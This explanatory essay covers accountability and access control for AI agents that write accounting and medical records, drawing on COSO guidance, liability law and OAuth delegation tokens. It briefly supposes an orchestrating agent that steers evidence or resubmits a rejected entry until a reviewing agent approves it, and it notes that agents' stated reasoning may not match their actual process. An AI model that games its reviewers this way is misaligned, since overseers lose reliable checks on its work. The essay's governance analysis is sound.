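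COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) adapts that framework to AI, including agents. Each AI tool should have a named owner with the authority to change it and accountability for the results. Companies should treat the tool's output as a claim that needs evidence, and human checking should be "proportionate to the risk". To decide how much checking is needed, they should consider how much damage an error could do, how fast it could spread and how hard it would be to detect. Checking can range from redoing all of the AI's work to examining a sample of exceptions.

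COSO does not expect a human to approve every entry. In one of its examples, an agent reconciles two sets of records and posts a match automatically if its confidence exceeds a threshold the company has tested and no policy exception arises. Everything else goes to a person. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, and staff then sample the results. Most of the human effort goes into setting and testing the threshold.

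An accrual is harder to automate safely than a match because no second record exists to compare it with until the bill arrives. COSO treats forecasts and other judgements separately, and calls for qualified people to review all material outputs. Whether someone has to review the $48,200 accrual therefore depends partly on the company's materiality threshold. A small company might need to have it reviewed, while a multinational could reasonably record it without review and test a sample of such entries later.

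When management relies on the AI, COSO also calls for stronger evidence, including the prompt, the configuration, the model version and the reasons for the sample chosen. Management is relying on the AI if a manager approves a posting based only on its output, but not if the manager redoes the work, for all items or a sample, and records the result. If Ms Lee's accounting manager quickly clicked to approve, the company would therefore have to prove more about the agent than if the manager had checked the estimate independently.

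None of this is law, and Deloitte advises companies to treat the guidance as an extension of the 2013 framework, not as "a prescriptive rulebook". Deloitte also says AI outputs that affect material journal entries and estimates should receive "appropriate human oversight", which lets each company decide how much oversight to apply.

### How preparer and approver can become one

Segregation of duties is one of the oldest internal controls. When people record an accrual, a clerk finds a job with no invoice, estimates the cost, drafts the entry and attaches the evidence. The ledger software holds the draft because the clerk's login isn't allowed to post it. A manager who took no part in the estimate then checks that the job took place, that the amount is plausible and that the cost belongs in this month. If the manager approves, the software posts the entry. When the bill arrives, someone compares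 it with the estimate, and a different employee pays it.

An honest mistake then gets through only if two people miss it, and fraud normally requires two people to collude. The control works because the manager has independent judgment and separate interests, and may know things the clerk does not. Software can enforce the separate logins, but it can't supply a second person's judgment, interests or knowledge.

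Suppose a company replaces the clerk and the manager with two agents, each with its own login. An access review would find no conflict, since neither agent can both prepare and approve an entry. But an orchestrating agent gives both their instructions. It may choose what evidence the approving agent sees, and could keep sending a rejected entry back until it passes. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that such a workflow can collapse traditionally separate roles into a single process. If the two agents instead share a login, the audit trail may not show that there were two.

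The problem gets worse if both agents run on the same model, since one flaw can then affect both. KPMG adds that an agent may rationalise another's wrong answer, or rely on it without checking because checking is outside its task. In an invented example, the preparing agent gets 20 of 1,000 accruals wrong. If an independent reviewer catches nine in ten of those errors, two reach the ledger. If the reviewer shares the flaw that caused the errors, it may catch none, and all 20 would be approved and reach the ledger.

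Using a different model for the review should help, and COSO lists comparing independent models among its control methods. But two different models can still make the same mistake if they see the same incomplete evidence. COSO would also keep people who can configure an AI tool from approving its output. That matters because anyone who can rewrite the accrual agent's instructions in effect helps prepare every entry it makes.

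### Who could approve the $48,200?

Suppose Ms Lee's accrual agent found three earlier bills from the maintenance firm, for $47,900, $48,300 and $48,400, and recorded their average, $48,200, as this month's expense. But half the plant was shut this month, and the firm did half its usual work. The bill will be $24,100, so the ledger overstates the expense by $24,100.

A reviewing agent that runs on the same model would probably average the same three bills and approve the result. A manager who knows about the shutdown or calls the plant would catch the error.

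COSO gives an illustrative case of a similar failure. An AI tool that accrued expenses from past invoices missed a supplier's switch from monthly to quarterly billing and failed to record an accrual the company needed. Staff found the omission when they compared the month's figures with what they expected, but it delayed the close and contributed to an adjustment the following month. The company then added alerts for changed billing patterns, a controller's review of the accrual logic at each close, and limits beyond which a human must investigate a variance. Only the variance limits would be likely to lead someone to check an individual entry.

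Ms Lee is an awkward choice of approver. She didn't estimate the bill, so she could review it afresh, but the accrual agent's authority comes from her. If she can also change its instructions, she has influence over both preparing the record and approving it. Her accounting manager is a better choice, though the manager probably reports to her. FINRA generally doesn't let a broker's supervisor report to the person they supervise, but no such rule applies to Ms Lee's company.

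The table compares the options by whether the approver has a separate login, whether the approval traces to someone other than Ms Lee, and whether the approver would look beyond the three old bills.

| Approver | Separate login | Traces to someone else | Looks beyond the old bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, as happened | No | No | No |
| Reviewing agent, same orchestrator and model | Yes | No | Unlikely |
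| Reviewing agent on another model, which the manager started | Yes | Yes | Only if it has other evidence |
| Ms Lee | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Accounting manager who rings the plant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A record of the delegation chain would make the third column easy to check. Software could trace the preparation and the approval back to the person who started each chain, and block the posting if that was the same person. Comparing logins would miss such cases, but the software could not check whether the approver had thought about the entry.

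### Can officers certify what they cannot reconstruct?

Some critics think that agents undermine the officers' certification itself. Li argues that Sarbanes-Oxley assumes that humans design, operate and monitor the controls, that a company can identify who operates each one, and that auditors can reconstruct the evidence. If an important part of the accounts depends on an agent whose logic is opaque and may vary from one run to the next, the chief executive's certification could mean less than it appears to. Li makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often this happens, but the accounting firm EY reports that many organisations can control an AI system's final output but can't consistently show how the system reached its decision.

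Officers have never reconstructed the entries they certify. The finance chief of a large company signs for millions of transactions, many of which depend on the judgement of clerks she has never met. A clerk may not remember in December why he estimated a bill as he did in March. Certification has always depended on tests of the controls, and the Exchange Act requires only the assurance that would satisfy a prudent official. An auditor can test the accrual agent by comparing its estimates with the bills that arrive later, without knowing how the model works. Because the agent's work is already digital, the auditor may be able to test every accrual instead of a sample.

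That reply seems right about reasoning, but it depends on the tested system staying the same. A good test result in June is weak evidence of how the agent will perform in September if the vendor changed the model in July, and an agent that handled routine bills well may fail when a supplier changes its billing practices. A clerk's judgement can also drift, but one clerk's mistakes do not usually affect every accrual in the company. The officers therefore have little basis for saying that the control worked unless they know which version ran, what information and instructions it had, and whether anyone has tested it since the last change.

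Li's objection is persuasive against a company that can't recover such facts, but much less so against one that can recover them but can't explain how the model reached its answer. The certification doesn't depend on a named person for each entry in either case. If the $48,200 proves wrong, a delegation chain would help the auditor find out who set the agent to work, but the finance chief could properly have certified the accounts without one.

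## Why should a human answer for the entry, rather than an organisation or the AI?

A company can lawfully close its books with no named person behind each entry, so the case for the proposed rule can't rest on existing law alone. The rule asks one person to explain an entry, correct it and bear the consequences, but one party may not be best placed to do all three. For example, a doctor can explain a drug change but can't pay for a lifetime of nursing care. A software vendor may be able to pay for that care, though it has never met the patient.

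### Software cannot be punished or questioned under oath

The simplest argument for a human assumes that someone must be open to punishment and questioning when a record proves wrong. An AI agent is open to neither, because it has no money, licence or liberty to lose and no reason to fear a perjury charge, so someone else must answer for the record. The Fashion Law's *Agentic AI Is Reshaping Commerce. Is the Law Ready?* likewise states that AI agents are not legal persons and so cannot owe duties or bear liability in their own name.

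An agent can produce an explanation on request, but its explanation is a poor substitute for testimony. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the reasoning a model writes out doesn't always match what happened inside it. If Ms Lee's accrual agent reported that it had checked the maintenance schedule, somebody would still have to check the logs to confirm it.

This argument rules out the agent but not the company. Courts can fine companies, regulators can withdraw their licences, and lawyers can question them. In US federal civil cases, Rule 30(b)(6) requires an organisation to choose someone to testify for it, and that person may learn the facts from its files beforehand. On this view, the company doesn't need to name anyone when the agent makes the entry.

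The need for testimony is a reason to name a human only if that person knew something about the entry. Someone who dealt with it at the time may remember a phone call to the plant, whereas a witness chosen a year later can only repeat what the files contain. Ms Lee never saw the $48,200, so she would know no more than a colleague who had read the logs.

### Personal exposure gives someone a reason to check

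A second argument concerns what people do before anything goes wrong.

1. People check more carefully when a mistake would cost them something.
2. If only the company pays, nobody inside it may feel the cost.
3. So an entry is more likely to get a proper check if a named individual will answer for it.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives a general version of the first premise, using an economic model of users who let AI agents operate their accounts on digital platforms. In the model, the company that provides the agent invests too little in safety because the platform and third parties bear some of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fix costs $30,000 and would prevent $100,000 of harm. A provider that bears a fifth of the harm would save only $20,000, so it would not pay for the fix. It would do so if it bore all the harm.

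That reasoning, however, supports holding the vendor responsible rather than the doctor. Exposure helps only if the exposed party can reduce the risk, and Dr Rao can't retrain the reconciliation agent. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reproduces policies from the American Medical Association (AMA), the main US physicians' body, that take the same position. Under these policies, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent the harm. Developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and physicians should not be liable for a technology's performance if they had no reason to know of concerns about it. The AMA has an obvious interest in limiting physicians' liability, but its reasoning is sound, though incomplete.

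The people handling a case can make checks that the vendor can't. Dr Rao can ask the patient whether they still take warfarin, and the accounting manager can ring the plant. If only the vendor were liable, the people who know the particular case would have no personal reason to use that knowledge. It seems sensible to split responsibility, so that the vendor answers for how the agent performs across thousands of patients and Dr Rao answers for checks she could reasonably have made on this one. How well people in her position actually check is a separate question, and blaming them for what they can't control would be a bad way to motivate them.

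### A record works like testimony

A nurse who reads in a chart that a patient takes apixaban usually can't verify it and has to take somebody's word for it. The philosopher Richard Moran argued in 2005 that telling people something differs from giving them evidence, because the speaker accepts responsibility for its truth. Applied to records, the argument is that readers rely on an entry as they would on a witness, and that because software can't take responsibility for a statement as a witness must, each entry needs a human who does.

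Yet people trust many records that have no witness. They trust the readings that a blood-pressure monitor sends to a chart because someone tested the monitor, even though nobody vouches for each reading. US courts partly follow the same principle. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6), they can admit a business's routine records without testimony from their author if a qualified witness explains how the business keeps them. But the rule also requires the information to have come from someone with knowledge, which is awkward for an entry that an agent inferred.

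The comparison with a monitor works when an agent records readings, but much less well when it makes judgements. Dr Rao's reconciliation agent had to decide which of two conflicting documents was current. Ms Lee's accrual agent had to guess the amount of a bill that nobody had sent. Testing that agent on ordinary months would have shown little about how it would handle a month when half the plant was shut.

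The testimony argument demands more than the proposed rule does, because a witness must have seen something. Attaching Dr Rao's name to a list she never opened can do harm, because the nurse may assume that a doctor confirmed it and take less care than she would with an entry marked "agent, not reviewed". Under AMA policy, AI tools should not generate records on a physician's behalf without the physician's consent and final review. According to the AMA, Texas law similarly requires practitioners who use AI under its statute to review all the records created with it. Both require a human who has read the entry, and a human at the far end of a delegation chain may not have read it.

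### Errors need someone who can fix them

Some entries will always be wrong, so every entry should lead the reader to a person with the authority to correct it. For example, a nurse in an emergency department who opens a patient's medication list at 2 a.m. and finds two blood thinners needs to be able to find someone who can correct the list if it is wrong.

At 2 a.m., however, Dr Rao is asleep, and an on-call pharmacist would be more useful. A staffed desk also remains available when individual staff retire or go on leave. Dr Rao can't say why the agent left warfarin on the list, so the traditional argument for asking the author, who knows what the entry was supposed to mean, is weak here. But she does know the patient and can decide which drug to stop, so the pharmacist may need to reach her, or a covering doctor, before changing anything.

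In finance, even that need is weaker. A shared mailbox that the accounting team reads every morning would be enough to get the $48,200 corrected. The argument supports requiring a contact who responds and can amend the record, which a department can provide. IMDA's framework, which lets organisations tie an agent to a department, would meet that requirement.

### Long chains let everyone point to someone else

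If warfarin wrongly stays on the medication list, the reconciliation agent's vendor can blame the hospital's discharge summary, the hospital can blame the clinic's old list, and the clinic can blame the company that trained the model. Each may be partly right. Tomašev and colleagues call the result an "accountability vacuum" and doubt that a user could reasonably audit agents several steps removed. *Response to Consultation*, Erik P's submission to the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates financial regulators internationally), lists five parties who may share responsibility: the model's developer, whoever fine-tuned it, whoever built the software around it, the company that deployed it, and the user. Each has an incentive to leave the cost of security to the others.

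The argument for a named human is that when many parties share responsibility, usually none of them acts, and that longer chains involve more parties. According to this argument, making one person responsible in advance prevents this inaction.

Contracts offer another way to prevent it. In the scheme that Tomašev and colleagues describe, a party that hires an agent holds that agent liable for the whole task, including any part the agent delegates. If A delegates to B and B to C, A claims against B even if C was at fault, and B then seeks recovery from C. The clinic would have someone to claim against without any individual's name on the entry.

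Claims of this kind can take years, and they fail if a company in the middle is insolvent or has disclaimed liability. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, providers of shopping agents use contract terms to disclaim responsibility for users' transactions, though courts may refuse to enforce terms that make the user responsible for everything. Even with perfect contracts, the nurse wouldn't know whom to ring. But a clinic that accepted first responsibility for everything its agents write would solve this problem as well as Dr Rao could. The argument therefore supports making one party responsible in advance, but it doesn't matter much whether that party is human.

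### The organisation holds the budget

The main rival to a named human is the organisation that uses the agent.

1. Whoever answers for harm should control its causes and be able to pay for it.
2. The organisation chooses the vendor, sets the agents' permissions and decides how much staff time to spend on checking.
3. It can pay damages that would bankrupt an employee.
4. So the organisation should answer.

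The law already makes organisations answer for their human staff, since employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work. US law on electronic transactions goes further and binds a company even when no employee did anything.

Most of that law is in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Forty-nine states have adopted it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under section 14, as enacted in Minnesota Statutes' *Sec. 325L.14* (2025), the parties' software can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the software did or the resulting terms. Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. Arizona Legislature's *Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature* explicitly includes an act of "the person's electronic agent". The drafters reasoned that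 software is a tool and that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results.

Similarly, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (U.S. Code, *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*) bars anyone from denying legal effect to a contract or record solely because an electronic agent helped create it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without an individual's review at the time, and its definition of "person" includes corporations.

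If Ms Lee's company had a purchasing agent, the maintenance firm had a sales agent, and the two agents agreed a $24,100 repair overnight, both companies would probably be bound by morning. Companies have traded on this basis for more than 25 years without a named human behind each order. Anyone who thinks that a serious legal record must be traceable to an individual has to explain why these records need not be.

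The statutes' limits are part of the explanation. Both cover dealings between two or more parties, which probably includes the accounting record of a purchase but fits a medication list less easily. E-SIGN also preserves legal duties other than requirements for paper, writing or a handwritten signature. A doctor can therefore sign electronically, but the hospital chart rule still determines which doctor must sign.

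E-SIGN does not say when an agent's action is attributable to someone. UETA's drafters had in mind programs that stay within preset limits. They foresaw software that might act more autonomously and left it to the courts. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, published by the arbitration body AAA-ICDR, summarises a paper by the body's president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman. They expect courts to apply doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, with costly and unpredictable results. AAA-ICDR has a commercial interest in that forecast. The Fashion Law is more optimistic and argues that existing law can allocate responsibility, even if the technology strains it.

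More fundamentally, a contract and a medical record serve different purposes. The maintenance firm wants payment and doesn't care who at the customer's end pressed a button. A company can make a contract binding by accepting responsibility for it, but a clinic can't make a medication list accurate that way. UETA and E-SIGN therefore show that an organisation can bear the consequences of an unreviewed record, but not that it can do without someone who knows whether the record is true. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that UETA itself lets individuals escape some automated transactions if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct a mistake, and that companies can't remove this protection by contract.

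A familiar complaint about corporate responsibility is that shareholders pay the fine while the manager who cut the checking budget keeps their job. This complaint supports naming the manager, but it gives little reason to name Dr Rao, who works with the agents and time the clinic gives her.

### Can anyone fairly take the blame for a learning machine?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that could rule out every candidate considered so far. He argued that it is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could know and control what it would do. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so it isn't fair to blame either of them, and the machine can't take the blame itself.

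Several philosophers deny that the gap exists, or think it is narrower than Matthias supposed. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that automated systems usually act in collaboration with people who set their goals, supervise them and can stop them, so responsibility stays with those people. Daniel Tigard later argued that holding someone responsible can mean asking for an explanation or expecting them to do better, as well as blaming them.

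Both points apply to record-keeping. Ms Lee could not have predicted an error of $24,100 on a maintenance bill, but she could have predicted that an agent estimating hundreds of bills would get some wrong, and she let it post them without approval. It seems fair to make her explain the entry and have it corrected. Matthias's worry is a stronger objection to punishing her for an error she had no practical way to catch, but a weaker one to making the company pay, because the law often makes companies pay for harm they did not foresee, as with defective products, and a company can spread the cost in a way a person can't.

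### Licensing the AI as a provider

Some US groups would let the AI service answer for its own work. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a conservative think tank, would create a new type of state-licensed healthcare provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". The provider would need a bond and insurance equivalent to a doctor's malpractice cover. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act memo* (2026) adds that new providers would spend two years on a provisional licence while the state medical board checked their safety data. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft from a network of conservative state legislators and businesses, would create the same type of provider. Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026) would license such providers under a new "board of autonomous medical practice".

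The argument for licensing AI is that patients need evidence of competence before treatment and compensation if treatment harms them. A licence provides the evidence and insurance provides the compensation, so neither requires a human clinician. Cicero Institute also has a practical motive, because AI services without a licence can't be reimbursed and must charge patients cash or sell to existing providers.

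Licensing an AI wouldn't really make the software answerable. Software can't buy an insurance policy or post a bond, so a company would have to do both, and that company would suffer if the state withdrew the licence. In effect, an organisation would still answer for the entry, though a regulator would have inspected its product. That may be a good arrangement, but it has the same weakness as relying on any organisation, because nobody in particular knows whether an entry is true.

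Doctors and nurses have objected on broader grounds. Tyroch's resolution, submitted to an AMA section in March 2026, asked for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The policy that AMA delegates adopted at their annual meeting in June was less absolute on licensing, which it directed the AMA to study (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). It also told the AMA to seek laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous tools to work within a physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction. AFT, a union that represents health workers, reports in *Healthcare workers warn* that nurses and physicians fear Cicero's proposal would weaken patient protections.

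The two camps agree more than this suggests. AMA policy already calls for developers of autonomous clinical AI to carry medical liability insurance, which is close to what Cicero proposes. They disagree about whether a physician must also direct the work.

Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reports two opposing views. In a framework on physicians' role, the AMA insists that doctors remain central to patient care. In an opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA, former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for some medical workflows by 2030 and argue that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes. If they are right, a rule that let doctors override every entry could hurt patients. That would be a reason to let the AI decide, but someone would still need to be able to explain a decision to the patient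 and get a mistake corrected.

Legislatures have settled little of this. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) reports that many states introduced bills on liability for harm from AI tools, but none had passed in 2026 as of its second-quarter update.

### Accept the liability or stop and ask

Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", which could combine the candidates for accountability. These are set points in a long chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens downstream, in effect insuring the user, or halt and ask the human principal for fresh authority.

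Suppose the clinic puts a firebreak in Dr Rao's chain just before the reconciliation agent calls the writing agent. If the vendor has agreed to accept liability, the agent changes the list at once, and the vendor pays if the patient bleeds. If the vendor has refused, the agent stops and asks Dr Rao. As with licensing, a company has to provide the money. Tomašev and colleagues also propose that agents put up a financial stake before starting a task, which someone must fund.

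The attraction is that doctors would spend their time on the entries nobody will cover. If a vendor refused to cover a class of entries at any reasonable price, that would be good evidence that a human should look at them. Cheap cover is weaker evidence that human review is unnecessary, because the price may be low either because the agent is accurate or because its errors are so hard to detect that few people ever claim.

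Compulsory insurance has the same limits on a larger scale. It ensures that a harmed patient gets paid even if the vendor collapses, but it can also weaken the incentive to check, although insurers respond with excesses and conditions. Erik P, who has patent applications on related technology, argues that insurance depends on attribution, because an insurer must price the risk and assign liability after an incident. His proposed credential would name the developer, deployer and operator, all of whom could be companies. Insurers therefore need to be able to trace responsibility, but not necessarily to a person.

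Money is also a poor remedy for some of the harm a bad record does. It can't reverse a haemorrhage, for example. The overstated accrual cost nobody any cash, so it is hard to see who would claim compensation, but it gave anyone who read that month's accounts the wrong profit figure.

### Which arguments need a person with a name

The table sorts the arguments by what the answerable party must be able to do.

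| Reason for having someone answer | What that party needs | Must it be an individual named in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Something to lose | No |
| Questioning under oath | Knowledge of the entry | Only if that person dealt with it at the time |
| A motive to check | Knowledge of the case, and a personal stake | Yes |
| Testimony to later readers | To have read the entry | Yes, if the entry is a judgement |
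| Correction | Authority to amend, and someone on duty | No |
| Long chains | First responsibility, fixed beforehand | No |
| Compensation | Money or insurance | No |

Most of these reasons support requiring an identifiable party that can be reached and is solvent or insured. An organisation can be that party, and it is much better placed than an individual to pay damages. The remaining reasons support requiring an individual, but only one who knows the case or has read the entry, so they lend little support to a name that the software attaches automatically at the end of a chain of steps.

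The case for a named human is therefore strongest for entries that rest on judgement and can do harm before anyone corrects them. Dr Rao's medication list is one such entry, and the clinic should back her financially. The case is weak for a routine match between two ledgers, where the company's name and a tested control would be enough. Ms Lee's accrual falls in between because it was a judgement, and a manager who rang the plant would have caught the error, but the error will become clear when the bill arrives within weeks, and the company can easily reverse the entry.

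## How can an access credential show on whose authority an agent acts?

Dr Rao is the obvious person to answer for the change to her patient's medication list, but she has no direct contact with the clinic's chart software. The request to end warfarin comes from the writing agent, two handovers away from the assistant she spoke to. If the software is to refuse writes that can't be traced to a person, it needs to find her name in something the writing agent presents with its request, usually an access token.

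### Access tokens and OAuth

An access token is a piece of data that a program sends with each request to show what it may do. OAuth, a widely used protocol for issuing tokens, involves four parties. In the clinic, these would be Dr Rao, her assistant agent, the chart software and an authorisation server, which handles logins and issues the tokens.

1. The assistant sends Dr Rao's browser to the authorisation server.
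2. She logs in there and sees a page listing what the assistant wants to do, such as read discharge summaries and change medication lists.
3. If she agrees, the server gives the assistant a token.
4. The assistant sends the token to the chart software with each request. The software checks that the token came from the server, has not expired and covers the request.

The assistant never learns her password, and she can give it fewer permissions than she has. In OAuth, a token's scope is the set of permissions it grants.

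Many tokens use the JWT format, a list of labelled statements (claims) with a digital signature. The server computes the signature from the claims with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if one character has changed, so an agent can't add a permission to its own token.

### Impersonation hides the agent

These steps cover a single agent. For longer chains, the internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, 2020) lets a program exchange one token for another. It distinguishes two possible results of the exchange.

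Under impersonation, the new token names only Dr Rao, so the chart software can't tell the agent from her. The log looks the same as if the agent had used her login, although nobody has shared a password. Under delegation, the token names both the agent and the person it acts for.

The proposed rule needs delegation. An impersonating token does lead to a named person, but it makes the agent's entry look like hers.

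A developer could set up impersonation by accident. To request a new token, a program sends the user's token and can add a second one that identifies the program. If it omits the second token, delegation is impossible under the standard. Even if it sends both, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both the user and the program.

### A token for Dr Rao's three agents

Suppose the clinic's server does use delegation. The assistant exchanges Dr Rao's token for one that names it as her agent, and uses that to call the reconciliation agent. The reconciliation agent exchanges this token for its own, and the writing agent does the same. The writing agent then holds a token like this, with the expiry time left out:

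```
{
  "iss": "https://login.clinic.example",
  "sub": "dr.rao@clinic.example",
  "aud": "https://chart.clinic.example",
  "scope": "medlist.read medlist.write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "writing-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "reconciliation-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "assistant-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The "iss" claim identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the system it is for. The top-level "sub", short for subject, identifies Dr Rao. The outermost "act", short for actor, identifies the agent making the request now. Earlier agents are nested inside it, with the earliest at the deepest level.

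A related claim, "may_act", identifies who is allowed to act for someone, whereas "act" identifies who is doing so. Dr Rao's original token could include a "may_act" claim naming her assistant, and the server could then refuse to let any other agent exchange that token.

The chart software can't always identify a person from such a token, because RFC 8693 doesn't require the subject to be a person and also allows pseudonyms. If "sub" is "user_12345", for example, somebody has to keep a list that links it to Dr Rao. FINRA accepts a similar arrangement for codes on order tickets.

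The other limit is that RFC 8693 lets software consider only the top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors, listed in nested entries, are "informational only". If the clinic learned that the reconciliation agent had been misreading discharge summaries, it might want to block any write to the chart that passed through that agent. A system that follows the standard can't use the nested entry to do this and can only log the agent's name for someone to find later.

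### Why nested names are weak evidence

That restriction makes sense because the authorisation server wrote the list of names. The server also signs the whole token, so the writing agent can't alter the list, but the reconciliation agent signed nothing. The signature therefore proves that the list came from the server, but not that each agent took part.

Inside one clinic, the names that the server puts in a token may be good enough evidence. The clinic already relies on that server to decide who can log in, and a compromised server would cause worse problems than a false name in a log. The evidence is weaker when a delegation chain starts in one company and ends in another, as Epic's plans for outside agents would allow, because the second company's server copies names from a token that the first company issued. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, warns that repeating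 earlier actors in a new token does not mean the server has authenticated them. A companion draft, IETF's *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), makes the same point about any reader who can see a chain but has no signed evidence from the earlier hops.

### Signed records for each handover

In June 2026 Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, identified three gaps in the existing standards:

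- A token shows its final permissions but not the limits that applied at each earlier hop.
- An agent that passes on authority leaves no proof of its own that it did so.
- The server has no way to pause a handover and ask the user for consent.

One proposal adds a claim, "delegation_chain", to the credential, with one record for each handover between agents, newest first. Dr Rao's grant to her assistant counts as the root authorisation, not a handover, so her three hops become a root and two records.

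Each record lists the agent that handed over the job, the agent that received it, and the time. It can also include the permissions, a plain-language summary and a reference to the user's original consent. The server must sign every record, and the draft recommends that the agent handing over the job also sign it with its own key. If both sign, somebody who breaks into the server can't forge a handover without also stealing an agent's key, and the company that runs the reconciliation agent can't easily deny that its agent passed on the job.

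The chart software can then check that the chain is unbroken. The agent handing over in each record must be the one that received in the previous record, and the last recipient must match the current actor in "act". If the older record ended with a scheduling agent and the newer one began with the reconciliation agent, the software would reject the token. An agent can't hide a step by deleting the record of it, because the token's overall signature covers the whole list.

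These checks also make the decision depend on the middle agents. If the clinic revokes the reconciliation agent's identity, any chain that includes it becomes invalid, even if every signature is still good. RFC 8693 alone doesn't offer this control.

The draft, however, allows a minimal record with no permissions and no signature from the agent. A clinic that used only minimal records would comply with the draft but leave the first two gaps open, because the chart would receive only the last token's permissions and the clinic would have to trust the server about the rest. It seems sensible to make both fields compulsory for medical or financial records.

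For chains between companies, the draft describes the second company's server re-signing the records it receives, so that the chart needs only one key to check them all. But unless the agents signed those records themselves, the chart then has only the second server's signature as evidence of handovers that happened elsewhere.

### Finding the root

The start of the chain matters most for the proposed rule. In the draft, the oldest record names the agent that received authority directly from the user, here the assistant. The chart software should confirm that this agent holds a valid root token, either by querying the authorisation server or by relying on the check the server made before signing. If it can't establish confidence in the root by any means, it should reject the request, as the proposed rule would also require.

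Another field points to evidence of the user's consent. In the draft's shopping example, this evidence includes the words the user saw ("Allow shopping assistant to manage cart"), the fact that she clicked a button, and the time. A separate note records that she said "manage cart" and that the agents took this to cover inventory operations, and it rates how far they went beyond her words as "medium". An equivalent note for Dr Rao might record that she asked for an updated list and the agents took this to include stopping a drug. An investigator would find that more useful than her name alone, because it shows how the agents broadened her request. But this field is also optional, and the example doesn't explain who decides the rating.

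Withdrawing authority also depends on the root. Under RFC 8693, an exchange does not tightly link the new token to the old one, so the writing agent's token might keep working after Dr Rao cancels the assistant's. In Liu and colleagues' draft, cancelling the root invalidates every later token. The cancellation may not reach the chart at once, so the draft recommends tokens that last only 5 to 15 minutes.

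Short-lived tokens improve security but complicate audits of records that a firm must keep for years. An auditor in the third year can't check whose authority an agent acted on using a token that expired after ten minutes, unless the record itself preserves the chain of delegation.

### Pausing for consent

To fill the third gap, the draft lets the server respond to a handover request with a web link instead of a token. The agent opens the link in the user's browser, which shows the user which agent would receive authority, what it could do and whether it belongs to another organisation. If the user approves, the agent repeats its request and gets the token.

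The draft recommends a pause when an agent is new to the user, when the work crosses into another organisation, and for high-risk operations such as financial transactions and deleting data. The server may skip the pause if a standing authorisation covers the handover, but should log that it did. IETF's *DAAP* (2026), an August profile for agent authorisation, is stricter. It lets an automated policy deny or narrow a request, but not replace the user's authenticated approval unless the organisation has explicitly set up a different model.

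How much a pause achieves depends on where it falls in the chain. Suppose the server asks Ms Lee for approval before her orchestrating agent hands over to the accrual agent. She would see a request for the accrual agent to post accruals this month, but not the $48,200, because the agent hasn't estimated it yet, so her approval would cover the handover but not the entry.

In Dr Rao's chain, the last handover comes after the reconciliation agent has compared the two lists. If the chain paused there, she could see "add apixaban, end warfarin", and her approval would be close to case-specific. If it paused one handover earlier, she could see only that another agent was about to look at the lists.

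### Each hop may only narrow

Scope narrowing has a simple formal statement. Let S₀ be the set of permissions that Dr Rao holds, and let S₁, S₂ and S₃ be the sets that pass at each of the three hops. The chain is valid only if

S₃ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀

where A ⊆ B means that every permission in A is also in B. For a chain of any length, Sᵢ ⊆ Sᵢ₋₁ must hold at every hop i. A set may equal the one before it. The comparison of S₁ with S₀ is IMDA's limit on the person who starts the chain.

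The table gives one chain that satisfies the rule and one that breaks it.

| Holder | Valid chain | Invalid chain |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Rao (S₀) | Read list, read summaries, change list, prescribe | Read list, read summaries, change list, prescribe |
| Assistant (S₁) | Read list, read summaries, change list | Read list, read summaries, change list |
| Reconciliation agent (S₂) | Read list, read summaries, change list | Read list, read summaries |
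| Writing agent (S₃) | Read list, change list | Read list, change list |

The invalid chain fails at the third hop, where the reconciliation agent passes on the power to change the list without having received that power. Dr Rao and her assistant both have it, but that doesn't make the chain valid, because neither gave it to the reconciliation agent.

The writing agent ends up with the same permissions in both cases, so a chart that received only the final token would accept both. To tell them apart, the chart needs the permissions at every hop, which is why the draft's optional scope field matters.

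Even in the valid chain, the reconciliation agent only compares documents, yet it must hold the power to change the list so that it can pass that power on. The clinic could avoid this by having the assistant call the writing agent directly once the comparison is finished. The order in which agents call one another therefore affects how much authority each needs.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, reaches a similar rule by treating the whole chain as one "composite principal". Its authority is the intersection of the permissions along the chain, meaning only those that every member holds, and only while they remain unexpired. For the invalid chain this is

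S₀ ∩ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃ = {read list}

so the write fails without anyone having to work out which hop went wrong. In a valid chain the intersection is simply the last set. Tallam argues that existing access-control software usually flattens the chain and judges only the most recent caller.

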